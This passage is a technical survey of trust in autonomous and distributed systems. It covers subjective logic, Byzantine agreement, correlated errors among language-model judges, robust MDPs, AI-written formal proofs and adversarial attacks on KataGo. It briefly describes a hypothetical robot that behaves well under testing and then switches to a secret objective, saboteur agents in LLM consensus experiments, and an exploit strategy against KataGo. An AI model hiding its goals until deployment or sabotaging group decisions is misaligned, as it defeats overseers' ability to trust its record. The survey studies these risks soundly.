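Genewein and colleagues concede in a footnote that building highly cooperative superintelligence will probably take more than measuring scores on mostly static tasks. Trivedi and colleagues propose dynamic evaluation, in which the other parties in a test adapt to the system being tested, so the test depends on that system's policy. The tester then has to decide how those parties learn, how deeply they model the system, and which kind of equilibrium the score should measure. Different choices could reverse the ranking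 of two systems.

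## What trust adds when systems are distributed and autonomous

An outside observer can use a score to judge how well an agent decides, but the people and machines around the agent must decide whether to rely on it. A pharmacist who hands medicine to a delivery robot can't see the robot's expected utility or watch it all the way to the ward. This problem is greatest for autonomous systems, which choose their actions in operation without step-by-step human instruction. It also affects distributed systems, whose components decide separately, exchange messages and may fail separately. Many researchers of such systems therefore want a standard for deployed machines that covers justified reliance as well as good decisions.

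### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is one party's willingness to rely on another, or its estimate that the other will perform. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, start from a definition in organisation theory, where trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to their actions, whether or not they can be monitored or controlled. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on a system.

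Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. Huang and colleagues cite a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot as a case of a driver trusting the system too much. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describes the opposite error on offshore oil rigs, where some drill operators ignored an autonomous system and made their own, less efficient decisions. People also rely on things they don't trust, such as online services whose privacy policies they dislike, so heavy use of a system is poor evidence that it deserves to be used.

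Devitt borrows a model from management research that divides trustworthiness into competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). Suppose two robots each complete 99% of their deliveries, but one reports its failures and the other logs them as successes. They are equally competent, but if their reward depends on the log, the dishonest one scores higher.

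It is unclear whether a machine can have integrity in this sense. Devitt suggests that honesty and good motives might matter mainly in the engineers and companies behind a system, as long as they report its technical properties truthfully to regulators and other experts.

The amount of trust a task requires also depends on what is at stake. Devitt's illustrative figures are 0.99 for a brain surgeon and 0.65 for a shop assistant. Expected utility explains the pattern. If relying on a system gains $G$ when it performs and loses $L$ when it fails, compared with not relying on it, reliance is worthwhile when the probability of success is above

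$$\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

A threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a loss 99 times as large as the gain. An algorithm that causes a robot to drop one pepper in ten may be acceptable on a farm, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a robot that lifts children from a sinking boat.

Deciding whether to rely on a system is an ordinary decision problem once the probability that it will behave well is known, but that probability is hard to justify. Devitt imagines a robot that passes every test for years because its makers programmed it to behave well until a certain date and then switch to a secret objective. No record of its behaviour before that date could reveal the switch. For complex systems, she proposes that people rely partly on the judgement of regulators, manufacturers and operating teams, but people would then have to establish whether those groups are trustworthy.

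### When optimal decisions are enough

In some settings, trustworthiness adds nothing to good decision-making. In the introduction to *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) say that an optimality condition can define trustworthiness in a closed environment where the only uncertainty is measurable risk. The delivery robot's single trip is one example. If everyone knows the routes, the values and the 10% chance of a fall, anyone can work out that an optimal robot will take the short route, and can decide whether to give it a parcel.

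In an open environment, the designer can't list every situation in advance, and the agent may have to form its own goals. Its behaviour then depends on what motivates it and what it has experienced. Abbass and colleagues report an argument by Kathryn Merrick and others that such motivation can make an agent more trustworthy in some ways and less in others. For example, a curious robot may learn its building faster but also record things the occupants would prefer to keep private.

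A defender of the simpler definition could argue that the designer can model the people who rely on the robot as part of its environment and reward it for serving them well. That works if the model is right, but the pharmacist still has to judge whether it is, and a high average score across many environments doesn't show how the robot will behave on this ward. Darryn Reid, one of the book's editors, goes further and argues that some uncertainty can't be measured at all.

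Abbass and colleagues also object to treating trust as something only people have. When both parties are autonomous, the machine must decide whether to rely on the person, too. A robot ordered to unlock the medicine cupboard needs to estimate whether the person is entitled to give that order.

### A theorem about creative machines

In the same book, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu present a pessimistic result. They start from a claim in psychology that autonomous and creative people tend to be untrustworthy. Their theorem is that an artificial agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be intrinsically untrustworthy from the standpoint of a fully informed rational observer.

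To prove it, they had to formally define autonomy, creativity, the ideal observer and the collaborative situations in which one agent might rely on another. They wrote the definitions in a logic for reasoning about what agents believe and want, and a program called ShadowProver found the proof.

The conclusion follows from the definitions, but the proof can't show that the definitions fit real machines, so critics should examine them. For example, "creative" could cover anything from a surprising chess move to a plan that deceives a partner, and only some of these give a partner reason to worry. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that the result is plausible beyond their particular assumptions and invite others to test it with richer formal systems. They conclude that engineers and legislators must actively limit what such machines can do, as societies do with creative people.

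If they are right, the two parts of the proposed standard conflict. An agent that finds good actions nobody anticipated is valuable for its decisions, but this ability also makes it harder to rely on. Devitt raises a similar concern about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was very strong, but human experts couldn't make sense of it at the time. She suggests that trust rises with competence up to roughly the human level and then falls, though she says this needs testing.

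### Calculating trust from a record

Software agents that deal with strangers need a way to calculate trust. Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis was an early attempt to provide one. His agents estimated how much they trusted another agent in a particular situation and cooperated if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The threshold rose with the perceived risk and fell with the other agent's perceived competence.

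Later systems focused on the evidence for trust. According to *Σ-Mem* (2026), which proposes a memory of this kind for language models, REGRET (2001) took account of social relations and context, FIRE (2004) combined several sources of reputation, and TRAVOS (2006) estimated the probability of good performance from past interactions.

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic keeps track of how much evidence there is as well as which way it points. In the form that Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, sets out, an opinion has four parts: belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$ and a base rate $a$, which is the probability one would assume without evidence. The first three add up to 1. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the usual formulas are

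$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2},$$

and the expected reliability is $b+au$. With a base rate of 0.5, three delivery robots might look like this.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trips | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 successes, no failures | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 89 successes, 9 failures | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

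The second and third robots have the same expected reliability, so an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to prefer either for a single trip. The difference in uncertainty matters to someone who could test the robots further, because a few more trips would change the estimate for the second robot much more than for the third. In *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2013) presents the ability to express uncertainty about a probability as the main addition to ordinary probabilistic logic. Bayesian statistics can express the same uncertainty with a probability distribution over the success rate, and each opinion in subjective logic corresponds to such a distribution.

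Subjective logic also has rules for combining opinions. Suppose two nurses have each seen the robot succeed eight times. If they watched in different weeks, there were 16 successes, so belief rises to 0.89 and expected reliability to 0.94. If they watched the same eight trips, the right rule averages their opinions, because adding the successes would count every trip twice. The combined opinion then stays at 0.80 belief and 0.20 uncertainty.

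Opinions can also pass along a chain. Jøsang, Pope and Hayward, in *Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, derive trust between strangers from the paths that connect them through people, organisations and software agents. A common rule multiplies the witness's belief by the listener's belief in the witness. If a newcomer has belief 0.5 and uncertainty 0.5 in a nurse as a witness, the nurse's belief of 0.80 gives the newcomer a belief of only 0.40, with uncertainty of 0.60 and an expected reliability of 0.70.

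All of these calculations assume that past trips are a fair sample of future ones. Observers would form an excellent opinion of Devitt's robot before its secret switching date. The method is strongest where conditions are stable and observers keep collecting evidence, as in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), which revises confidence in a safety argument while the system runs.

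### Reasoning about what another agent intends

A record of successes doesn't distinguish an agent that can't do a task from one that won't. In a logic for systems whose agents have goals and intentions, Huang and colleagues define competence trust as a belief that another agent is able to do a task, and disposition trust as a belief that it is willing to.

One example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40 and then either splits it equally or keeps it all. In the Nash equilibrium, Alice doesn't invest because Bob would keep all 40 dollars.

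In a simplified version of their definitions, Alice's trust that Bob will do $\psi$ is

$$\text{competence}=\sum_h \beta(h)\max_{x\in L(h)}P(\psi\mid h,x),\qquad \text{disposition}=\sum_h \beta(h)\min_{x\in I(h)}P(\psi\mid h,x).$$

Here $h$ is a possible history, including what Bob has privately decided so far, and $\beta(h)$ is the probability Alice assigns to $h$. $L(h)$ contains every intention Bob is permitted to form, and $I(h)$ contains those he might form.

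Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will only consider sharing the money and a 40% chance that he will only consider keeping it. Bob could share in either case, so her competence trust is 1, but her disposition trust is 0.6. Investing is then worth 12 dollars on average, compared with 10 for withholding. If Bob might form either intention in both cases, her disposition trust, which is a minimum, falls to zero even if he would usually share. Disposition trust therefore measures Bob's guaranteed level of willingness, which can be far below Alice's best estimate.

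Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Alice generally can't observe which intentions Bob might form, and suggest using her expectations about him instead. They also prove that no algorithm can check every statement in the full logic against every such system. Restricted versions of the logic are decidable, some efficiently, so an engineer may be able to verify a claim about trust in a small enough model.

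### Agreement when some members may lie

Trust is hard to establish between two parties, and harder in a distributed system, whose members must often act together without knowing which of them are faulty. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty member may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different members. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport showed in the early 1980s that a group using unsigned messages needs at least $3f+1$ members to guarantee agreement when up to $f$ are faulty.

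An example with only three robots, one of them faulty, shows why. A leader tells robots A and B to pass on the left or the right, and A and B then tell each other what they heard. The healthy robots must pass on the same side, and if the leader is healthy, they must follow its order.

| Faulty robot | Leader tells A | Leader tells B | B reports to A | A reports to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | left | left | right | left |
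| Leader | left | right | right | left |
| A | right | right | right | left |

In the first row, A must go left, because the leader is healthy. A receives the same messages in the second row, so it goes left there too. In the third row, B must go right, and it also receives the same messages in the second row. In the second row, where the leader is faulty, A therefore goes left and B right, although both are healthy. More rounds of messages wouldn't help, since a faulty robot can keep sending messages that make the rows look the same.

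The same argument applies to larger groups. If some method let a group of $3f$ members tolerate $f$ faults, three robots could each simulate a third of the group and tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

A fourth robot solves the problem. Each of the three followers now takes the majority of three messages: the order it received from the leader and the reports from the other two followers. If the leader is healthy, a faulty follower can corrupt only one of these messages. If the leader is faulty, all the followers are healthy and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same result. Signatures that nobody can forge would also solve the problem, because A could show B the leader's signed order.

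A member that stops working is easier to deal with, and $2f+1$ members are enough to tolerate $f$ such crashes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies this smaller number to language models by treating their mistakes as crashes and taking a majority vote. If a reliable program counts the votes, $f+1$ matching correct answers outvote $f$ wrong ones. But unlike a crashed computer, a mistaken model still casts a vote, and the guarantee fails if more than $f$ models make the same mistake.

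Another limit of Byzantine agreement is that the healthy members may agree on something false. If fog hides a pedestrian from every car at a crossing, the cars can follow the protocol perfectly and still agree that the road is clear.

### Votes and shared mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet analysed in 1785 when a vote finds the truth. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, a majority is right with probability

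$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=0.972.$$

If the judges always make their mistakes on the same cases, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the extra two judges do not improve accuracy.

Most groups are somewhere in between. Suppose each judge is still right 90% of the time, but 5% of cases fool all the judges and their other mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right about 94.2% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 95%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves a general version of this limit and compares it with votes from 28 language models on four tasks. Correlation can also change how many votes a committee should require to accept a claim, especially if a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection.

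Several recent measurements suggest that shared mistakes are common among language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the main test this was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6.

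The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of items the best judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

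That explanation is harder to apply to legal questions with one correct option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so voting could not identify the model that was right.

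### Following the majority or the experts

Instead of counting every vote equally, a group can follow the members most likely to be right. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) considers cars that share what they see at a crossing. It ranks each car by how much of the crossing its camera covers and how large a pedestrian appears in the image. A car trusts any other car that is at least as good on every such measure. Under the paper's two-expert rule, a car changes its belief only if two better-placed cars contradict it.

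They tested the rules on 20 simulated systems with 100 random assignments of beliefs. Before the systems shared anything, 52.7% of the beliefs were wrong.

| Rule | Errors introduced | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50% | 8% |
| Single best expert | 3% | 50.4% |
| Two experts | 2% | 50.8% |

These percentages can't all be shares of the total number of beliefs, since only 47.3% were correct to begin with and a rule can't turn more than that from correct to incorrect. They are better evidence for how the rules rank than for exact rates.

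The majority rule was bound to do badly here because Condorcet's result reverses when voters are usually wrong, making a majority less likely to be right than a single voter. Three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time. Saidi and colleagues found that the majority rule did better than the two-expert rule in a group whose members had error rates of 0 to 22%, but that no rule helped in a group with error rates of 80 to 95%.

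The experts' advantage also comes partly from the set-up, because the simulation gave lower error rates to the systems with better measurements. The simulation shows how much a group can gain from a correct ranking, but not how to obtain one. The measurements cover competence but not integrity. If an attacker controlled the two cars with the best view, every other car would accept their false reports under this rule, while a majority of honest cars with decent cameras would have resisted them.

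### Networks of language-model agents

Language models now work in teams, so researchers have begun to test whether the classical guarantees apply to them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no preference about the number. In the first 600 runs no agent was faulty, but the groups reached a valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of 4.

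Most failures occurred because agents ran out of rounds before agreeing. They rarely settled on a bad number, even with saboteurs present. In runs without saboteurs, mentioning in the instructions that they might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. A designer who only wanted to prevent deception could easily miss this effect of suspicion.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and added a filter from classical control theory. Before an agent sees the proposals, the filter sorts them and removes a fixed number from each end. If the proposals are 2, 20, 22, 23 and 49 and the filter removes one from each end, the agent sees only 20, 22 and 23. In one test the filter removed six proposals from each end, more than the number of saboteurs, because a real defender would rarely know how many saboteurs there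 are.

| Saboteurs | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

All of these groups satisfied the $3f+1$ condition, so the failures don't contradict the theorem. The theorem guarantees that some procedure will produce agreement, but a language model following a prompt may not carry it out. The filter supplies part of such a procedure. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and the saboteurs pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter was sure to remove them. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler saboteur could stay within the honest range.

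Both experiments used small models, and much stronger ones may agree more easily. A more lasting difficulty is that most real tasks don't produce numbers a program can sort. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) points out that agents exchange chains of reasoning and unreliable estimates of their own confidence, so the classical conditions don't apply directly. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence isn't safe either, because a faulty agent can also misreport its confidence, as *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) observes.

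Agents could instead learn whom to rely on. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has language models negotiate repeatedly with a hidden adversary in the group and rate one another after each game. One version uses a Jøsang-type reputation formula. As its title suggests, agents can identify the right partners and still fail to reach agreement with them. Agents may also fail to act on what they know. *Σ-Mem* cites work from 2025 in which language models abandoned correct answers under pressure from their peers. This would make their errors more alike, while voting depends on errors being independent.

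The agents in these experiments at least share a designer. In an open network, agents from different companies find one another, delegate tasks and make payments, and one agent's output may become another's instruction. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, argue that making each agent safe on its own can't settle whether such a network is trustworthy. They list five things that a participant needs to verify:

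- the identity and abilities of the other agents
- whether each agent stays within the permissions it was given, including when it passes a task on
- where information came from
- whether group decisions can withstand bad members
- who is accountable and who gets paid

Zhu and colleagues propose a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter secretly, as a common basis for checking some of these. It could prove that a particular agent accepted the pharmacist's delivery and had permission to open the cupboard. They accept that it couldn't establish whether the agent's reasoning was correct.

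## Robustness as part of the definition

Most calculations of trust rely on the assumption that future conditions will resemble past ones. A designer who doubts this can keep the same mathematics but require the agent to cope with a whole set of possible environments, or to meet extra conditions regardless of its reward. Such tools protect a single agent against errors in its model, much as Byzantine agreement protects a group against faulty members.

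### Planning for the worst model

The delivery robot's designer put the chance of a fall on the short route at 0.1. Suppose the engineers know only that this chance, $p$, lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The short route's expected utility, $10-50p$, then lies between 2.5 and 7.5, while the long route is still worth 4. A planner that gives every value of $p$ in the range equal weight takes the short route, because its expected utility averages 5. A worst-case planner compares 2.5 with 4 and takes the long route.

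A robust MDP extends worst-case planning to sequences of decisions. It replaces the MDP's single list of transition probabilities with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible lists, called the uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a policy's robust expected return as its lowest expected return over that set. The usual aim is to make this number as high as possible:

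$$\pi_{\text{rob}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ V^{\pi}_{P}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{P}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ when the true probabilities are $P$. The formula describes a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the model that gives that policy the lowest value. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses this link with two-player games to build intuition and find counterexamples.

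The table compares the robot's two routes for a single trip and for repeated trips. In the repeated case, the robot makes no more trips after a fall, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| True value of $p$ | Short, one trip | Long, one trip | Short, repeated | Long, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 4 | 51.7 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4 | 26.3 | 40 |
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 4 | 10.6 | 40 |

The worst-case planner takes the long route in both versions. On a single trip, this caution costs it 3.5 if $p$ is really 0.05 and saves it only 1.5 if $p$ is 0.15. In the repeated version caution is a much better bargain, since it costs 11.7 at the favourable end and saves 29.4 at the other. The worst-case rule ignores this difference, because it never looks at how well the rejected route might have done. (Minimax regret is a rule that does.)

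The decision also depends on where the designer draws the edge of the set. If the range for $p$ stopped at 0.115, the short route's worst case on a single trip would be 4.25, and the cautious robot would take that route. Data from the short route can help to place the edge, but a robot that always takes the long route can't collect it. If 400 trips on the short route produced 20 falls, a standard 95% confidence interval for $p$ would run from about 0.029 to 0.071, which would put the worst case at about 6.4.

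### Rectangularity

Finding the best robust policy is NP-hard for arbitrary uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. To avoid this, researchers usually assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the imaginary opponent's choice of probabilities in one part of the problem doesn't affect its options elsewhere.

In the strictest version, (s,a)-rectangularity, the opponent chooses separately for every pair of a state and an action, as *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) sets out. The Bellman equation then needs only one extra minimum:

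$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of possible probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for ending up in $s'$. The planner can solve it by repeated passes, just as in ordinary value iteration. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a planner can find an optimal robust policy in polynomial time if the set is convex as well as rectangular. (A convex set also contains every mixture of its members.)

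This convenience can make the robot too cautious. Suppose a route worth 10 crosses two floors, and a conference crowd on either floor would reduce that value by 3. The crowd can't be on both floors, so the true worst case is 7. A rectangular set lets the opponent choose the conditions on each floor separately, so it includes a crowd on both, and the worst case drops to 4. If an outdoor route is always worth 5, the rectangular planner goes outdoors and gets at least 2 less than it would have indoors.

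A looser version, s-rectangularity, allows links between the actions available in one state. Suppose the cleaner mops one of two corridors, and the robot earns 10 in the dry corridor and 0 in the wet one. If the robot always takes the same corridor, its worst case is 0. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 5 whichever corridor is wet. An (s,a)-rectangular set would break the link and add a model in which both corridors are wet, so tossing a coin would no longer improve the worst case. Grand-Clément notes that randomized policies are hard to explain to practitioners, for example in medicine, where they would make part of a treatment decision random.

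*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) measured how much the shape of the uncertainty set matters. At one level of uncertainty, a policy that ignored the uncertainty had a worst case of 31.51 over an s-rectangular set, and robust planning raised this to 38.69. Over a second set, in which a few shared factors determine all the transition probabilities, the same policy had a worst case of 35.63, and robust planning raised it only to 36.56. Much of the apparent need for caution therefore came from the choice of set. According to the paper, the s-rectangular policy may also sacrifice performance under other feasible models to improve its worst case.

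Uncertainty sets built from independent shared factors are called r-rectangular. Researchers introduced them to make robust planning less conservative, and the resulting problems also turned out to be easy to solve. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that a planner can find the right answer to such a problem by solving an (s,a)-rectangular problem over a larger set.

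### Limits and requirements

Sometimes the designer is fairly sure of the model but doesn't want to trade certain harms against reward. A constrained MDP handles this by giving each step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and setting a budget $d$ for the total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

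Suppose the hospital allows falls on at most 4% of single trips, and $p=0.1$. The best policy is to take the short route 40% of the time, which is worth $0.4\times5+0.6\times4=4.4$ on average.

A larger penalty for falling would not do the same job as the constraint. When $p=0.1$, an extra penalty of 10 per fall makes the two routes equally good. If the extra penalty is slightly smaller, the robot always takes the short route, and if it is slightly larger, the robot never does. Even at exactly 10, the reward gives the robot no reason to stop at 40%. The extra penalty that balances the routes also depends on the model, and would be 70 if $p$ were 0.05. The limit directly expresses what the hospital wants, but it applies only to the average, so a robot can meet it and still fall three times in one week.

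Other requirements concern the order of events. Engineers often write them in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", so

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{fallen}\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\,(\text{ordered}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\text{delivered})$$

requires that the robot never falls and that every order eventually leads to a delivery. The second half matters because a robot that stayed in its depot forever would satisfy the first.

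A requirement such as "never open the cupboard until a nurse has signed" depends on the past, so the robot's current position isn't enough to check it. The usual solution is to write the requirement as a logical formula, translate the formula into an automaton that tracks progress, and add the automaton's state to the MDP's. A planner can then search for the policy with the highest probability of meeting the requirement. However, the automaton can be enormous for complicated formulas.

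These requirements can reverse a decision based on discounted reward. In the repeated version with $p=0.05$, the short route has the higher value, 51.7 against 40, but a robot that takes it 100 times has only a 0.6% chance of never falling. Under the requirement, the robot should therefore take the long route, even though the model is the same and undisputed.

### Proving that a system meets its specification

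Once the conditions are written down, the designer has to show that the system meets them. Testing covers only the cases someone tries, while formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that covers every case the model allows.

Computer scientists write $M\models P$ when a system $M$ satisfies a property $P$, and add a description of the environment, $E$, if the proof depends on one. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the computer scientist Jeannette Wing adapted this for machine learning:

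$$D,\,M\models P.$$

$M$ is now a trained model and $D$ is the data. The property might be that the model treats two groups of applicants fairly, or that tiny changes to an image never change the label the model gives it. Since the model will receive inputs that nobody has collected yet, $D$ must describe future data as well as past data, for example with a probability distribution. The property may also hold only with a certain probability.

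*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for whole AI systems, with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

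For the delivery robot, the world model could be that $p$ lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and the specification could be that at most 4% of trips end in a fall. A policy that takes the short route on a quarter of its trips meets the specification, because even at $p=0.15$ only 3.75% of all its trips end in a fall.

The world model can leave out details such as the colour of the walls, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. The guarantee then holds in the real corridor as long as the corridor behaves like some member of the set. But if the designer allows every $p$ from 0 to 1, the policy can take the short route on at most 4% of its trips, so a safer guarantee again requires a more cautious policy.

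### How much cheaper proofs have become

Proofs about real software used to be so laborious that few projects attempted them. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because a language model can write proofs even if it makes mistakes. A small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid step, and the model tries again.

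Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into statements about all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. For any input under 64 MB, each program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

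The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the new work achieved. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much stronger than proving that it doesn't crash. A library could be proven not to crash and still return the wrong answer every time. The new guarantees also apply only to the tested entry points, and to a model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faulty hardware, programs with several threads, or code that the program loads from elsewhere at startup.

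Within weeks, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, had a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind prove stronger properties, concerning the security of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One was forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. Robustness is part of what such a proof establishes, because the property must hold against any attacker the model allows.

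### What a proof rests on

The standard objection is that a proof holds only for its model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, welcome AI-written proofs as a way of finding bugs. But they argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also optimistic about verification, but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been "formally verified", because people use the term to mean very different things.

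People get specifications wrong even when writing them is the whole task. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write programs along with proofs of their correctness. They found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Some of the problems came from ambiguous English sentences that two people could reasonably formalise differently. In any of these 80 entries, a valid proof of the wrong statement would have passed the checker.

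The error can also lie beneath the verified part. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen that produced wrong outputs because of a bug in a lower layer, which gives access to special processor instructions. This account is disputed, and the other side distinguishes a bug in that layer from a bug in the library, though either can corrupt a user's data.

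Engineers can partly answer this by shrinking the part that people have to take on trust. The Signal proofs come to about 6.5 million lines but rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, so a human reviewer has to read only one line in 250. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the security firm Zellic all worked on compiled machine code. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that this removes the need to trust the compiler that translates a programmer's code for the processor. Some trust always remains. An Ethereum Foundation review of proofs about SP1, a virtual machine, lists assumptions that include the correctness of the proof checker itself, the translation of the official processor manual, and certain lookup tables.

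Engineers can also test the specification against what it describes. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and according to OpenNET the remaining differences were known edge cases. The proof has to assume only that the formal description is accurate, and the tests give evidence for that assumption without proving it.

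Both replies work best when the environment is an engineered system with a manual, such as a processor, rather than somewhere like a hospital corridor. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that traditional model-based methods can't handle the complexity of systems such as self-driving cars, whose surroundings and goals keep changing. They think simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate such a system as a whole. Since nobody can list every cause of danger at design time, they also see a trend towards runtime assurance, which checks the system's behaviour while it operates. For example, a simple monitor could send the robot by the long route whenever its wheels start to slip.

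Such a monitor fits the guaranteed-safe scheme fairly well. It may be simple enough to verify even when the robot's main program isn't, and it can react when the corridor no longer matches the world model. But it still has to detect the mismatch in time, and it is hard to write a monitor for unforeseen events. It also doesn't help if the specified objective is wrong. Proofs now take less effort, which has made it practical to verify far more software, but this has done much less to show that a model of a street or a hospital ward is right.

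### When the model is right and the player still fails

A program can also lack robustness in a world that its designers have described perfectly. The rules of Go are completely known, and by 2022 the open-source program KataGo played far better than any human. That year, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that they had trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo was superhuman, although training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

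The attacker was not good at Go, and amateurs could beat it. Its best strategy was to get KataGo to surround a small group of stones with a large ring, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned this strategy and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program in early 2023, without computer help during the games.

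KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

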